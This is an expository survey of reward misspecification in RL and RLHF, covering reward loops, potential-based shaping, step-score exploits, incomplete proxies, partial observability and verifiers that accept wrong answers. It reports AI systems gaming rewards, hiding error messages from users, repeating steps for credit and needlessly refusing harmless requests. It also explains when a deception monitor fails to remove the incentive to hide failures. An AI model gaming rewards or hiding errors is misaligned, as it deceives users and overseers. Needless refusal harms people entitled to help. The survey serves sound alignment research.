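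People taught both kinds of program to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as comments reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising programs stayed on the path collecting praise. Simulated teachers who punished wrong moves and gave a large reward only at the house succeeded with every program, so the task was learnable. Among the reward-maximisers, programs that could plan ahead were generally harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, because a better maximiser finds the rewarding loop sooner.

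Teachers did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps more when the program was exploiting it than when it wasn't. In the first version, they praised the planning programs slightly more than the trial-and-error ones. This is stronger evidence than the 2015 results, because the teachers could see the failure and had been told that their bonus depended on the dog's performance. However, ten days is a short time to work out why the dog kept turning round at the door.

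People eventually praise a learner less when it succeeds. In another experiment, 41 people watched a dog walk perfectly for seven days before it followed the six-step loop. The average total feedback for the loop had fallen to +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. But a reward-maximiser that has already found a loop keeps following it, so its teacher never sees seven days of perfect walking.

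In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people normally learn from praise by treating it as information. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading the work, whereas a learner that only wanted the praise would have no reason to continue.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

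In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without making loops pay. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their method. The trainer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a reward for each move from *s* to *s′*:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

For the dog, let the potential be −4, −3, −2 and −1 along the path, 0 at the house and −5 in the garden. Without discounting (γ = 1), each correct step along the path earns +1. The six moves of the loop earn +1, +1, +1, −4, 0 and +1, which add up to zero. The dog still gets a point for leaving the garden, but it loses four points on entering, which cancels everything it gains on the lap.

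The same thing happens in any loop because each potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the learner enters a state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. With discounting, the terms in the middle also cancel, and the total over *n* moves is

γ*ⁿ*Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*).

The first term is zero if the learner reaches a goal with a potential of 0, and it shrinks toward zero if the learner wanders forever. Either way, the added rewards total −Φ(*s₀*). For a dog at the start, that is 4 points whether it walks to the house or circles forever. Adding the same amount to every policy's total cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them.

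The theorem assumes that the original reward is right. If the trainer forgets to reward the dog for entering the house, walking there and circling both earn 4 points, and the added rewards don't break the tie. The cancellation can also fail if the trainer cuts a run short and still counts the potential of the last tile, because the dog then earns credit for where it is standing when the run stops.

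The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of algorithms, adding these rewards is equivalent to using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Initial estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. A badly chosen potential can therefore keep the learner from finding the best policy, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

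People don't naturally give feedback in this form. In the example, the penalty for stepping off the path beside the house has to be four times the reward for a correct step. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study used praise and scolding of similar size, and many praised the dog for walking the wrong way along the path.

### Feedback read as advantage

Another approach is to keep people's feedback as it is and change how the learner uses it. COACH, an algorithm that James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats each response as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is the total reward the learner can expect after taking the action minus what it can expect from following its current policy. COACH makes an action more likely in proportion to the feedback. It doesn't add up later feedback, because an advantage already accounts for the future, so the learner gains nothing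 extra by repeating a loop of praised steps.

If people's feedback measures advantage, praise should fade as the learner improves, because an action the policy always takes has an advantage of zero. The experiments only partly support this. In the 2019 experiment, people still gave correct intermediate steps about 0.43 on average after the learner had seven perfect days. The extra praise does little harm under COACH, because an action the learner always takes can't become more likely.

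When people compare two clips of behaviour instead of scoring them, RLHF often assumes they prefer the one with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues have argued that people may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose choices are closer to the best available. If so, a reward model fitted under the usual assumption learns something close to the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other.

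Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward is harmless because the best policy earns a total of zero and every worse policy earns less. But Marklund and colleagues report that learners did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when Knox and colleagues (2024) used approximations of the advantage as the reward.

A small constant error is enough to cause this. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant that the model adds to every step, because it raises both totals equally. With a reward of 1 for entering the house and a γ of 0.95, stepping from the second path tile back to the first has an advantage of about −0.088. If the model adds 0.1 to every step, the walk to the house is worth 0.37, while pacing between those two tiles forever is worth 1.14.

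### Rewarding a promising position

Marklund and colleagues examine a different mistake, in which the learned reward reflects a state's value, meaning the reward a learner can expect to collect from there on. A person comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a better position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, the usual method recovers each state's value, up to a constant, and treats it as a reward.

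The main example has three states. The learner waits in the first, where the reward is 0, and moves to the second with a small probability. The second state is a step towards the goal and has a reward of −1. The learner can choose to stay there indefinitely. The third state is the goal, which gives a large reward and sends the learner back to the first.

Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 100 points and the chance of leaving the first state is 1% per step. Going round averages about 0.97 points per step. If the reward model mistakenly gives the second state 5 points instead of −1, going round appears to average 1.03 points per step, while staying in the second state appears to earn 5. The learner therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. A mistaken reward of 1 point, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have been enough to cause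 this.

The example is extreme because the learner can rarely reach the goal but can stay beside it without limit. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever a task combines these two features, though they proved the result only for their example. They cite an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who used a learned reward to train a program on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The program had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

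Potential-based shaping would have avoided this by rewarding the *change* in how promising the position is. The program would have been rewarded once for climbing the ladder and penalized by the same amount for climbing down, apart from discounting. The learned reward instead kept rewarding the program for every moment it spent at the top.

### Step scores for language models

A language model can't return to an earlier state in the same way, because everything it has written stays in the text. But if a scorer rewards a correct step each time it appears, the model can repeat the step and earn the reward again. Trainers use step scores because a single score for the final answer gives little guidance on long problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate step scores require expertise and careful annotation. Accurate scores aren't enough, though,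 because it also matters how trainers combine them.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training on mathematics problems. A model wrote a nine-step answer. The first three steps, which set out the approach, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six, which carried out the solution, scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Cheng and colleagues consider the negative scores reasonable because those steps contained errors.

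The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The three opening steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps get negative totals, including the two that scored well. Training therefore makes the opening more likely and the solution less likely. Stopping after the third step would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole answer. A correct solution with nine good steps would have earned about 8, so the scoring gives the model an incentive to add steps, but it also steers a model that often makes mistakes away from solutions that would earn more.

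Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so an answer's score is that of its worst step. The nine-step answer then gets −0.70, and training makes every step up to the one with that score less likely. Training collapsed almost immediately with sums, but models trained with minimums matched those trained on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

Other researchers have seen models repeat themselves for credit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward when its critiques of answers resembled human-written ones. Late in training it began to repeat the same critiques, and its reward for resemblance rose while its reward for judging the answers correctly fell. The researchers instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes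 models that repeat early steps to collect partial credit. Its remedy is to subtract 0.3 from the reward if a model repeats itself without reaching the answer, and to give a correct final answer full marks regardless of how its steps scored.

Averaging the step scores stops the total from growing without limit, but models can exploit an average too. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when 40% of the reward came from the average step score, models split simple operations into many small steps. If eight of ten steps are correct, adding ten trivial correct ones raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 90%. Under another rule, which divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step to score 1 out of 1.

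A potential would handle repetition better. After each step, the trainer could estimate the chance that the final answer will be right, and reward the change in that estimate. Repeating a step would then earn nothing unless it raised the estimate. The trainer would still need a separate reward for the final answer, for the same reason that the dog needs a reward for entering the house.

Taking the minimum can also reward a model that never tries to solve the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the three opening steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. The exploits they observed include answers that only discuss the problem and answers with one step or none. Their best model was trained with step scores plus a small share of rewards, about 10%, for correct final answers.

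## What the evaluator does not measure or cannot see

Better ways of combining scores don't help if the scores leave out something that matters, such as an article's accuracy or an error message the evaluator never saw. Training can then settle on behaviour that scores well but isn't what was intended.

### One budget for two attributes

Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between an article's readability, *a*, and its accuracy, *b*. The article's true value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. When readers compare equally accurate articles, they always correctly prefer the more readable one. The trainers use *a* as the reward. But once the system is using all ten units, it can raise *a* only by lowering *b*.

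| Readability (training reward) | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Training leads to (10, 0) from every starting split. If it starts from the best split, (5, 5), the article loses 29% of its value, and almost two-thirds of that loss comes from moving the last unit. If it starts from (1, 9), the articles get better until the split reaches (5, 5) and then get worse.

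Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and would always like more of each. A state *s* is possible only if no attribute is below its minimum and C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. A robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot changes the world step by step until its reward is as high as possible. If the world settles in one state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its minimum there.

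The proof is short. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without losing reward, then use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. This would raise the total reward, so the world was not yet in the state with the highest reward.

The argument depends on the assumption that C rises with every attribute, so that giving up some accuracy always makes room for more readability. That assumption fails when attributes support each other. Suppose muddled facts make the prose harder to read, so that *a* can never exceed 2*b*. The most readable article then has *a* = 6.67 and *b* = 3.33 and is worth 4.41, only 1.4% less than the best article. If the same effort always raised both attributes equally, rewarding readability would produce the best article.

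Even if clarity and accuracy are correlated in existing articles, they may not keep rising together. Careful journalists may write articles that are both clear and accurate, but a system can write clearly about events that never happened.

### How bad the result is

Leaving an attribute at its minimum isn't always harmful. If an article's true value were 2*a* + *b*, all ten units should go to readability, and leaving accuracy out of the score wouldn't lower that value.

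Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a second theorem about when the damage has no limit. It assumes that, for every level of value, the feasible states with at least that much value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. If this holds, and an attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough, maximising the reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

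Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak, because the attribute may reach its minimum before much harm is done. He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, and rewarding one attribute can do harm under those measures too. The article's value, which never falls below zero, is an example.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. Some ignored attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully maximising the reward must then leave things worse than they were. The article system meets this condition whenever it spends all ten units and gives some to each attribute, because

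(√*a* + √*b*)² = 10 + 2√(*ab*),

which is more than 10, the square of the value at (10, 0). The condition fails if the system starts by wasting effort. An article at (2, 2) is worth 2.83, so ending at 3.16 is an improvement. The same incomplete reward can therefore improve a poor system and damage a good one.

Adding accuracy to the score may not be enough. If the trainers reward *a* + 0.9*b*, the system still ends at (10, 0), because a unit of readability always earns more than a unit of accuracy. If they reward 3√*a* + √*b*, the system stops at (9, 1), where the article is worth 4.00. The second reward gives accuracy much less weight, but it includes the diminishing returns that make the last remaining unit of accuracy valuable.

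Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider rewards that rise with every attribute people value but may trade those attributes off differently from how people would. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some reward of this kind leads to that state, however little people like it. In their example, a restaurant system with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The proof shows that such rewards exist, but not how often training would produce one.

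### Repairing an incomplete score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its reward ignores. Any gain in reward is then a real gain. For example, a system that starts at (2, 2) and has to keep accuracy at 2 can use the wasted effort to reach (8, 2), which is worth 4.24. However, it is difficult to protect attributes that nobody has listed or measured.

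Another remedy is to change the reward as the situation changes. At (1, 9), a little more readability adds three times as much value as the same amount of accuracy, so the trainers should reward readability. At (5, 5) the two add equally, so they should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a procedure reaches the best state under their assumptions, provided the other attributes stay fixed at each step. Neth objects that trainers would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need an incomplete score.

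Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better score. People can often tell the direction of a change without measuring its size. But moving from (5, 5) to (6, 4) lowers the article's value by 0.5%, which few readers would notice. A minimum standard may be more practical. If the trainers can check that accuracy is at least 2, the worst outcome from (5, 5) is a loss of 5%, even though they never measure accuracy above 2.

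Omitting an attribute from the score leads training far from the intended behaviour when giving up that attribute allows more of what the score measures. The loss is large if people highly value the last few units of the attribute, and small if something prevents those units from being given up.

### Judging by what seems to have happened

An evaluator can value the right things and still reward the wrong behaviour because they don't know what happened. Lang and colleagues model this as follows. Let G(*s*) be the true worth of a course of events *s*. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log, and assigns a probability B(*s* | *o*) to each course of events that might lie behind it. To the evaluator, the observation is worth the average

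Σ B(*s* | *o*) G(*s*).

When evaluators compare two observations, they usually prefer the one with the higher average, and the larger the difference, the more reliably they do so. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good each course of events looks, and training maximises that instead of G.

Lang and colleagues' software assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which the user dislikes, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

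If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A user who thinks these are equally likely values the log at their average, −2. The table shows two cases calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Policy | Installation succeeds 50% of the time; user 50% suspicious | Installation succeeds 10% of the time; user 90% suspicious |
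|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | Worth 1, looks like −2 | Worth 1, looks like −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | Worth 3.5, looks like 3.5 | Worth −2.5, looks like −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | Worth 3.0, looks like 4.5 | Worth −3.4, looks like −2.9 |

When installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors is worth half a point less than logging them but looks a full point better to the user. The user is already quite suspicious in this case, but the incentive to hide errors would disappear only if they believed that a silent log had more than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated feedback and found that the behaviour switched exactly where their formula predicts.

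A more suspicious user can cause a different problem. When installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver. But the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Training therefore favours an installation attempt that will probably fail, because a visible error at least proves that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors in this example "deceptive inflation". A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and the evaluator overestimates it more, on average, than it overestimates the best policy. They call the needless installation attempt "overjustification". A policy shows overjustification if it is worth less than the best policy but the evaluator underestimates it less than it underestimates the best policy. They compare this to a student who spends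 a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

When each course of events always produces the same observation, RLHF can prefer a worse policy to the best one only if the evaluator overestimates the worse policy more, underestimates it less, or both. This is because how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, and this difference must be larger for a worse policy that looks better.

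Training can also make an initially correct belief wrong. If half of the silent logs initially hide failures, the user's estimate of −2 is correct on average. Once the assistant always attempts the installation and hides its errors, every silent log hides a failure. A user who knew this would value the policy at 3.0 and prefer honest logging. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who always knew the current policy would judge it correctly on average, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

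### When unlimited feedback leaves the reward open

Trainers who know what the user sees and believes can try to correct for gaps in what the user sees by looking for a reward that would explain the user's choices, given those beliefs. Sometimes several different rewards would explain the choices equally well.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for either kind of success gives the log the same average value as a reward of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off. The user would make the same choices under either reward, however many comparisons the trainers collected. But with the second reward and a 50% chance of success, hiding errors is worth 8 and logging them is worth −1.5, so a learner that inferred that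 reward would hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. A change to the worth of events belongs to the ambiguity if some reward function can produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for each observation. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines the worth of every course of events up to a constant.

Hidden events don't always create ambiguity. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, installing NumPy produces no output when it succeeds, so the user can't tell a successful installation from no attempt. The trainers can still learn the value of everything else from other logs, then work out the value of a silent success from how the user rates a silent log.

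Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated user in four settings. Ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the CUDA example with 50% success and 50% suspicion, where the feedback left the reward ambiguous. One of the three successes was luck, because the reward was ambiguous there too.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

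*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests that people judge by features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. They don't assign probabilities to complete histories of what happened on a computer. If a person praises a clip believing that the hand grasped the ball, and trainers know this, they can credit the praise to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did.

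This works only if people's beliefs vary enough. Suppose grasping the ball is worth *g* and having the hand near it is worth *n*. If people believe in every clip that the hand is doing both or neither, their ratings determine only the sum *g* + *n*. Rating one clip in which they believe the hand is near the ball but not holding it gives *n*, and subtracting *n* from the sum gives *g*. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs behind people's ratings span all the combinations of features that can occur.

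Trainers may not know which features people use. Lang and Forré show that a different set is enough if a linear translation can turn it into people's own features in a way that fits their beliefs. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations for this, but present no experiment.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worth of events. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related source of error, in which a wrong model of how the environment changes distorts the beliefs and therefore the reward learned from comparisons.

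### Showing more of the process

Another approach is to have a person or another system examine what the evaluator missed. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that belief models are impractical for open-ended tasks because they need hand-written lists of possible beliefs, and that capable agents learn to get past a fixed monitor. Their monitor is a language model that trains alongside the agent. It reads the full record of what the agent did and writes a critique, which a separate verifier checks against the record.

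The verifier gives the monitor a positive score for exposing real deception, zero for correctly reporting none, and a negative score for anything else, including missed deception. The agent's reward falls by a multiple of the monitor's score. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains through deception from the evaluator's errors, both the agent and the monitor are honest at equilibrium. A similar result holds for an imperfect verifier if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's average error on every possible record and critique is less than half the score for a correct exposure.

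In the CUDA example with 50% success, hiding errors looks one point better than logging them. Half of the attempts fail, so a monitor that catches every hidden failure removes the incentive to hide them if the penalty for each one exceeds 2 points. A less reliable monitor needs larger penalties, because each deception it misses gives it a negative score, which raises the agent's reward. If it catches three-quarters of hidden failures, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. If it catches only half, the penalties for caught failures and the bonuses for missed ones cancel, so no penalty is large enough. This may be why Li and colleagues' method updates the monitor faster than the agent.

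In tests on language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-play. Its advantage in completing tasks without deception was 15.3% for searching and 39.8% for online shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. The results are encouraging, but the models are small, and a full record helps only if the verifier can tell whether a critique of it is right. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof, which an evaluator can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

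### Asking after the consequences are known

Evaluators can also wait to give feedback until they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. If the shopper rates the advice before buying, a false claim that a television meets the requirement can earn a high rating.

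Liang and colleagues' method simulates the shopper's decision and its outcome, then shows the outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper about the product, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. The training feedback came from a language model playing the shopper. When it gave ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the decisions fell below zero. Both rose when it saw the simulated outcomes first.

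The chatbots were then tested on 200 people. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
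| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings were slightly higher for the chatbot that gave much worse advice. This is good evidence for using delayed feedback in tasks where the important consequence is easy to identify and soon becomes clear.

Hindsight can be partial too. In the study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more. A buyer who paid twice the lowest suitable price might therefore remain satisfied, though the decision scores only 0.5. In the CUDA example, finding out later that CUDA is missing wouldn't help the user tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried, because CUDA is missing in both cases. The user would have to discover whatever makes a failed installation worse than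 no attempt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.

### How much hidden events can cost

The evaluator's errors limit the harm that hidden events can do. Let J be a policy's true average worth and J_obs how good it looks. If training chooses π because it looks at least as good as the best policy π\*, then

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ [J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π\*) − J(π\*)].

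In the case with 50% success, the user overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 and judges honest logging correctly, so the loss can be at most 1.5, and it is actually 0.5. In the case with 10% success, the limit is 5.4 and the loss is 3.5. More generally, if evaluators misjudge every policy by at most ε on average, the loss can't exceed 2ε. The limit of ε has to hold for the policies that training might reach, so checking the evaluator's judgement of the starting policy isn't enough.

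Hidden events therefore cause little loss if they are rare, if they matter little to the evaluator, or if the evaluator usually guesses correctly what happened. The resulting policy can also be very close to the intended one. In a single installation, hiding errors differs from logging them honestly by one setting, and the loss is half a point. If an assistant handles twenty such installations and the user judges each separately, training favours the wrong setting in all twenty, and the loss grows to ten points.

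## Rules and tests that right answers pass and wrong answers can pass too

In the installation example, the assistant gained by hiding errors because the user could not see what had happened. Training can also go wrong when the whole answer is visible, if wrong answers can satisfy the rule used to judge them.

A rule is necessary but not sufficient if every right answer meets it and some wrong answers do too. For example, a correct sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but so does a function that returns 1, 2, 3 whatever the input. A program that fails this test must be wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Researchers use the term "verifier" for the program, test suite, rubric or model that accepts or rejects answers during training. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

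Adding a rule that every right answer passes can catch more errors without rejecting any right answers. In practice, many rules reject some right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers recognise on average only 86 to 93% of the correct ones, often because of unexpected formatting or notation. Tests of code tend instead to accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a known wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. When language models wrote new tests to catch such fixes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

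A verifier can also accept a wrong answer by misapplying a good rule. Suppose a medical rubric gives a point for stating the maximum daily dose. If an answer says only "take the usual dose" and gets the point, the grader has misjudged it. If an answer states the dose correctly and then recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, it deserves the point, but the rubric is missing a rule. Trainers can fix misjudgement by finding a better grader, and omissions by adding rules. The learner gets the same reward in both cases, so accepted errors spread in the same way.

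### Prohibitions that doing nothing satisfies

A list of prohibitions is an extreme case, because an empty reply violates none of them. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are harmful, and a reply earns a reward of 1 if it contains no harmful content and 0 if it does. A model that refuses every request scores 1 on average, which is higher than the 0.99 scored by a model that answers every harmless request and refuses four of the five harmful ones.

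Trainers can also reward help, but the outcome then depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalty. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request earns a reward of *h*, an answer to a harmful request gets a penalty of *c*, and a refusal gets zero. Answering then earns more on average than refusing only if the chance that the request is harmful is below *h*/(*h* + *c*). If *c* is 99 times *h*, the best policy refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most requests just above that threshold are harmless.

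Safety training often makes models refuse too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each pair is correct, but harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and models learn to refuse when they see that wording elsewhere. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a method called Deep Alignment often made models refuse 10% or more of harmless requests. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), a method called R2D made models refuse harmful requests at a high rate, but it often made them refuse many more harmless ones too.

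Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models. Their results for five of them on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look risky, vary widely:

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Gives unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
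| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of needless refusals and unsafe answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Models that needlessly refused more often didn't tend to give fewer unsafe answers, as they would if these refusals were simply a side effect of blocking harm. The Qwen model had low rates of both. However, the audit compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so it can't show how much of the refusal came from rewards or examples that covered only harm. The two language models that graded the replies agreed well about refusals but disagreed substantially about which answers were unsafe.

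### When accepted errors spread

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal depends only on whether an answer passes, not on how the policy divides its probability among passing answers. That division can still change during training, and Moya and colleagues worked out when it shifts towards wrong answers.

They sort answers into right answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every right answer. Let *p* be the probability that an answer passes, and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. The probability of a right answer is then *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate

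(1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*) − *p* × (rate of increase of *q*).

The first term is what the policy gains by passing more often, and the second is what it loses as errors take a larger share. By Proposition 3.1, reward rises while correctness falls during some period of training exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. The reward never falls under exact gradient ascent, so any fall in correctness happens while the reward is rising.

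A growing share of errors doesn't immediately cause such a fall. In the earlier coding example, right answers became slightly more common at first, even though the share of passing answers that were flawed grew from the first update.

Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the flawed share to grow. For each group, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes that group more likely. The flawed share grows exactly when

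(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* |*s*_H − *s*_G|² > 0.

The logarithm of the ratio of errors to right answers changes at the rate (*s*_H − *s*_G) · *g*, where *g* is the gradient of the reward. Because the probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, *g* equals *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*s*_G + *q s*_H − *s*_N]. Rewriting the sum in square brackets as (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*(*s*_H − *s*_G) and taking the dot product with *s*_H − *s*_G gives the condition.

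Moya and colleagues call the first term of the condition correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours errors over right answers. For example, if complete, tidy code passes more often than fragments do, and shortcuts are tidier still than real solutions, then learning to write tidy code helps the shortcuts most. The second term, which they call hack bias, arises because accepted errors make up a share *q* of the rewarded answers and so provide that share of the push. Hack bias is never negative, but negative leakage can keep errors from growing.

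### One right answer, one flawed and one failing

The coding example is the simplest case, because each kind of answer has its own adjustable number. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. In the condition above, *s*_H − *s*_G is then +1 for the flawed answer's number and −1 for the right answer's. The leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the flawed share grows only if

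2*q* − 1 > 0,

which is the condition stated earlier for that example, that flawed answers already make up more than half of those that pass.

One half is also the boundary between two basins. Let θ_G and θ_H be the numbers for the right and flawed answers. Under exact gradient ascent, exp(−θ_G) and exp(−θ_H) fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If the flawed answer starts out more common, exp(−θ_G) can't fall below that difference, so θ_G has an upper limit. θ_H can rise without limit, so the policy eventually gives only the flawed answer. If the right answer starts out more common, the same argument shows that the policy eventually gives only the right answer.

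A policy that starts near the boundary takes a very long time to converge. For example, one that starts with 4.9% right, 5.1% flawed and 90% failing answers moves toward the flawed answer, but by the time 99% of its answers pass, the flawed share of passing answers has risen only from 51% to about 60%. Further change is slow because little reward is left to gain, so most training runs would probably stop before the flawed answer takes over.

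The figure of one half also depends on there being only one right answer and one flawed answer. Suppose right answers make up 40% of the total and come in eight equally common versions, each with its own parameter. A single flawed answer that makes up 10% is then twice as common as any one right version, so it takes over, even though it starts as only a fifth of the answers that pass. With eight right versions, the threshold falls from one half to one ninth. A flawed answer that always takes the same form can therefore displace right answers that vary. In a real model, the right versions share parameters and probably reinforce one another, which would raise the threshold again.

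### The same reward under a different learning rule

Under another learning rule, replicator dynamics, the flawed share doesn't change at all. Replicator dynamics come from the study of natural selection. The probability of each answer changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward and *r̄* the average reward. Right and flawed answers both earn 1, so they grow by the same proportion and their ratio stays fixed.

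| Start: right, flawed, failing | End under softmax gradient ascent | End under replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | All flawed | 25% right, 75% flawed |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | Half right, half flawed | Half right, half flawed |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | All right | 75% right, 25% flawed |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trace the difference to plain gradient ascent, which reinforces more common answers more strongly. They show that group relative policy optimisation has the same winner-take-all tendency. Penalising each update for moving away from the current policy removes this extra reinforcement and produces replicator dynamics. Proportional copying in a genetic algorithm also preserves the ratio of two strings with equal scores, apart from chance and the effects of crossover and mutation.

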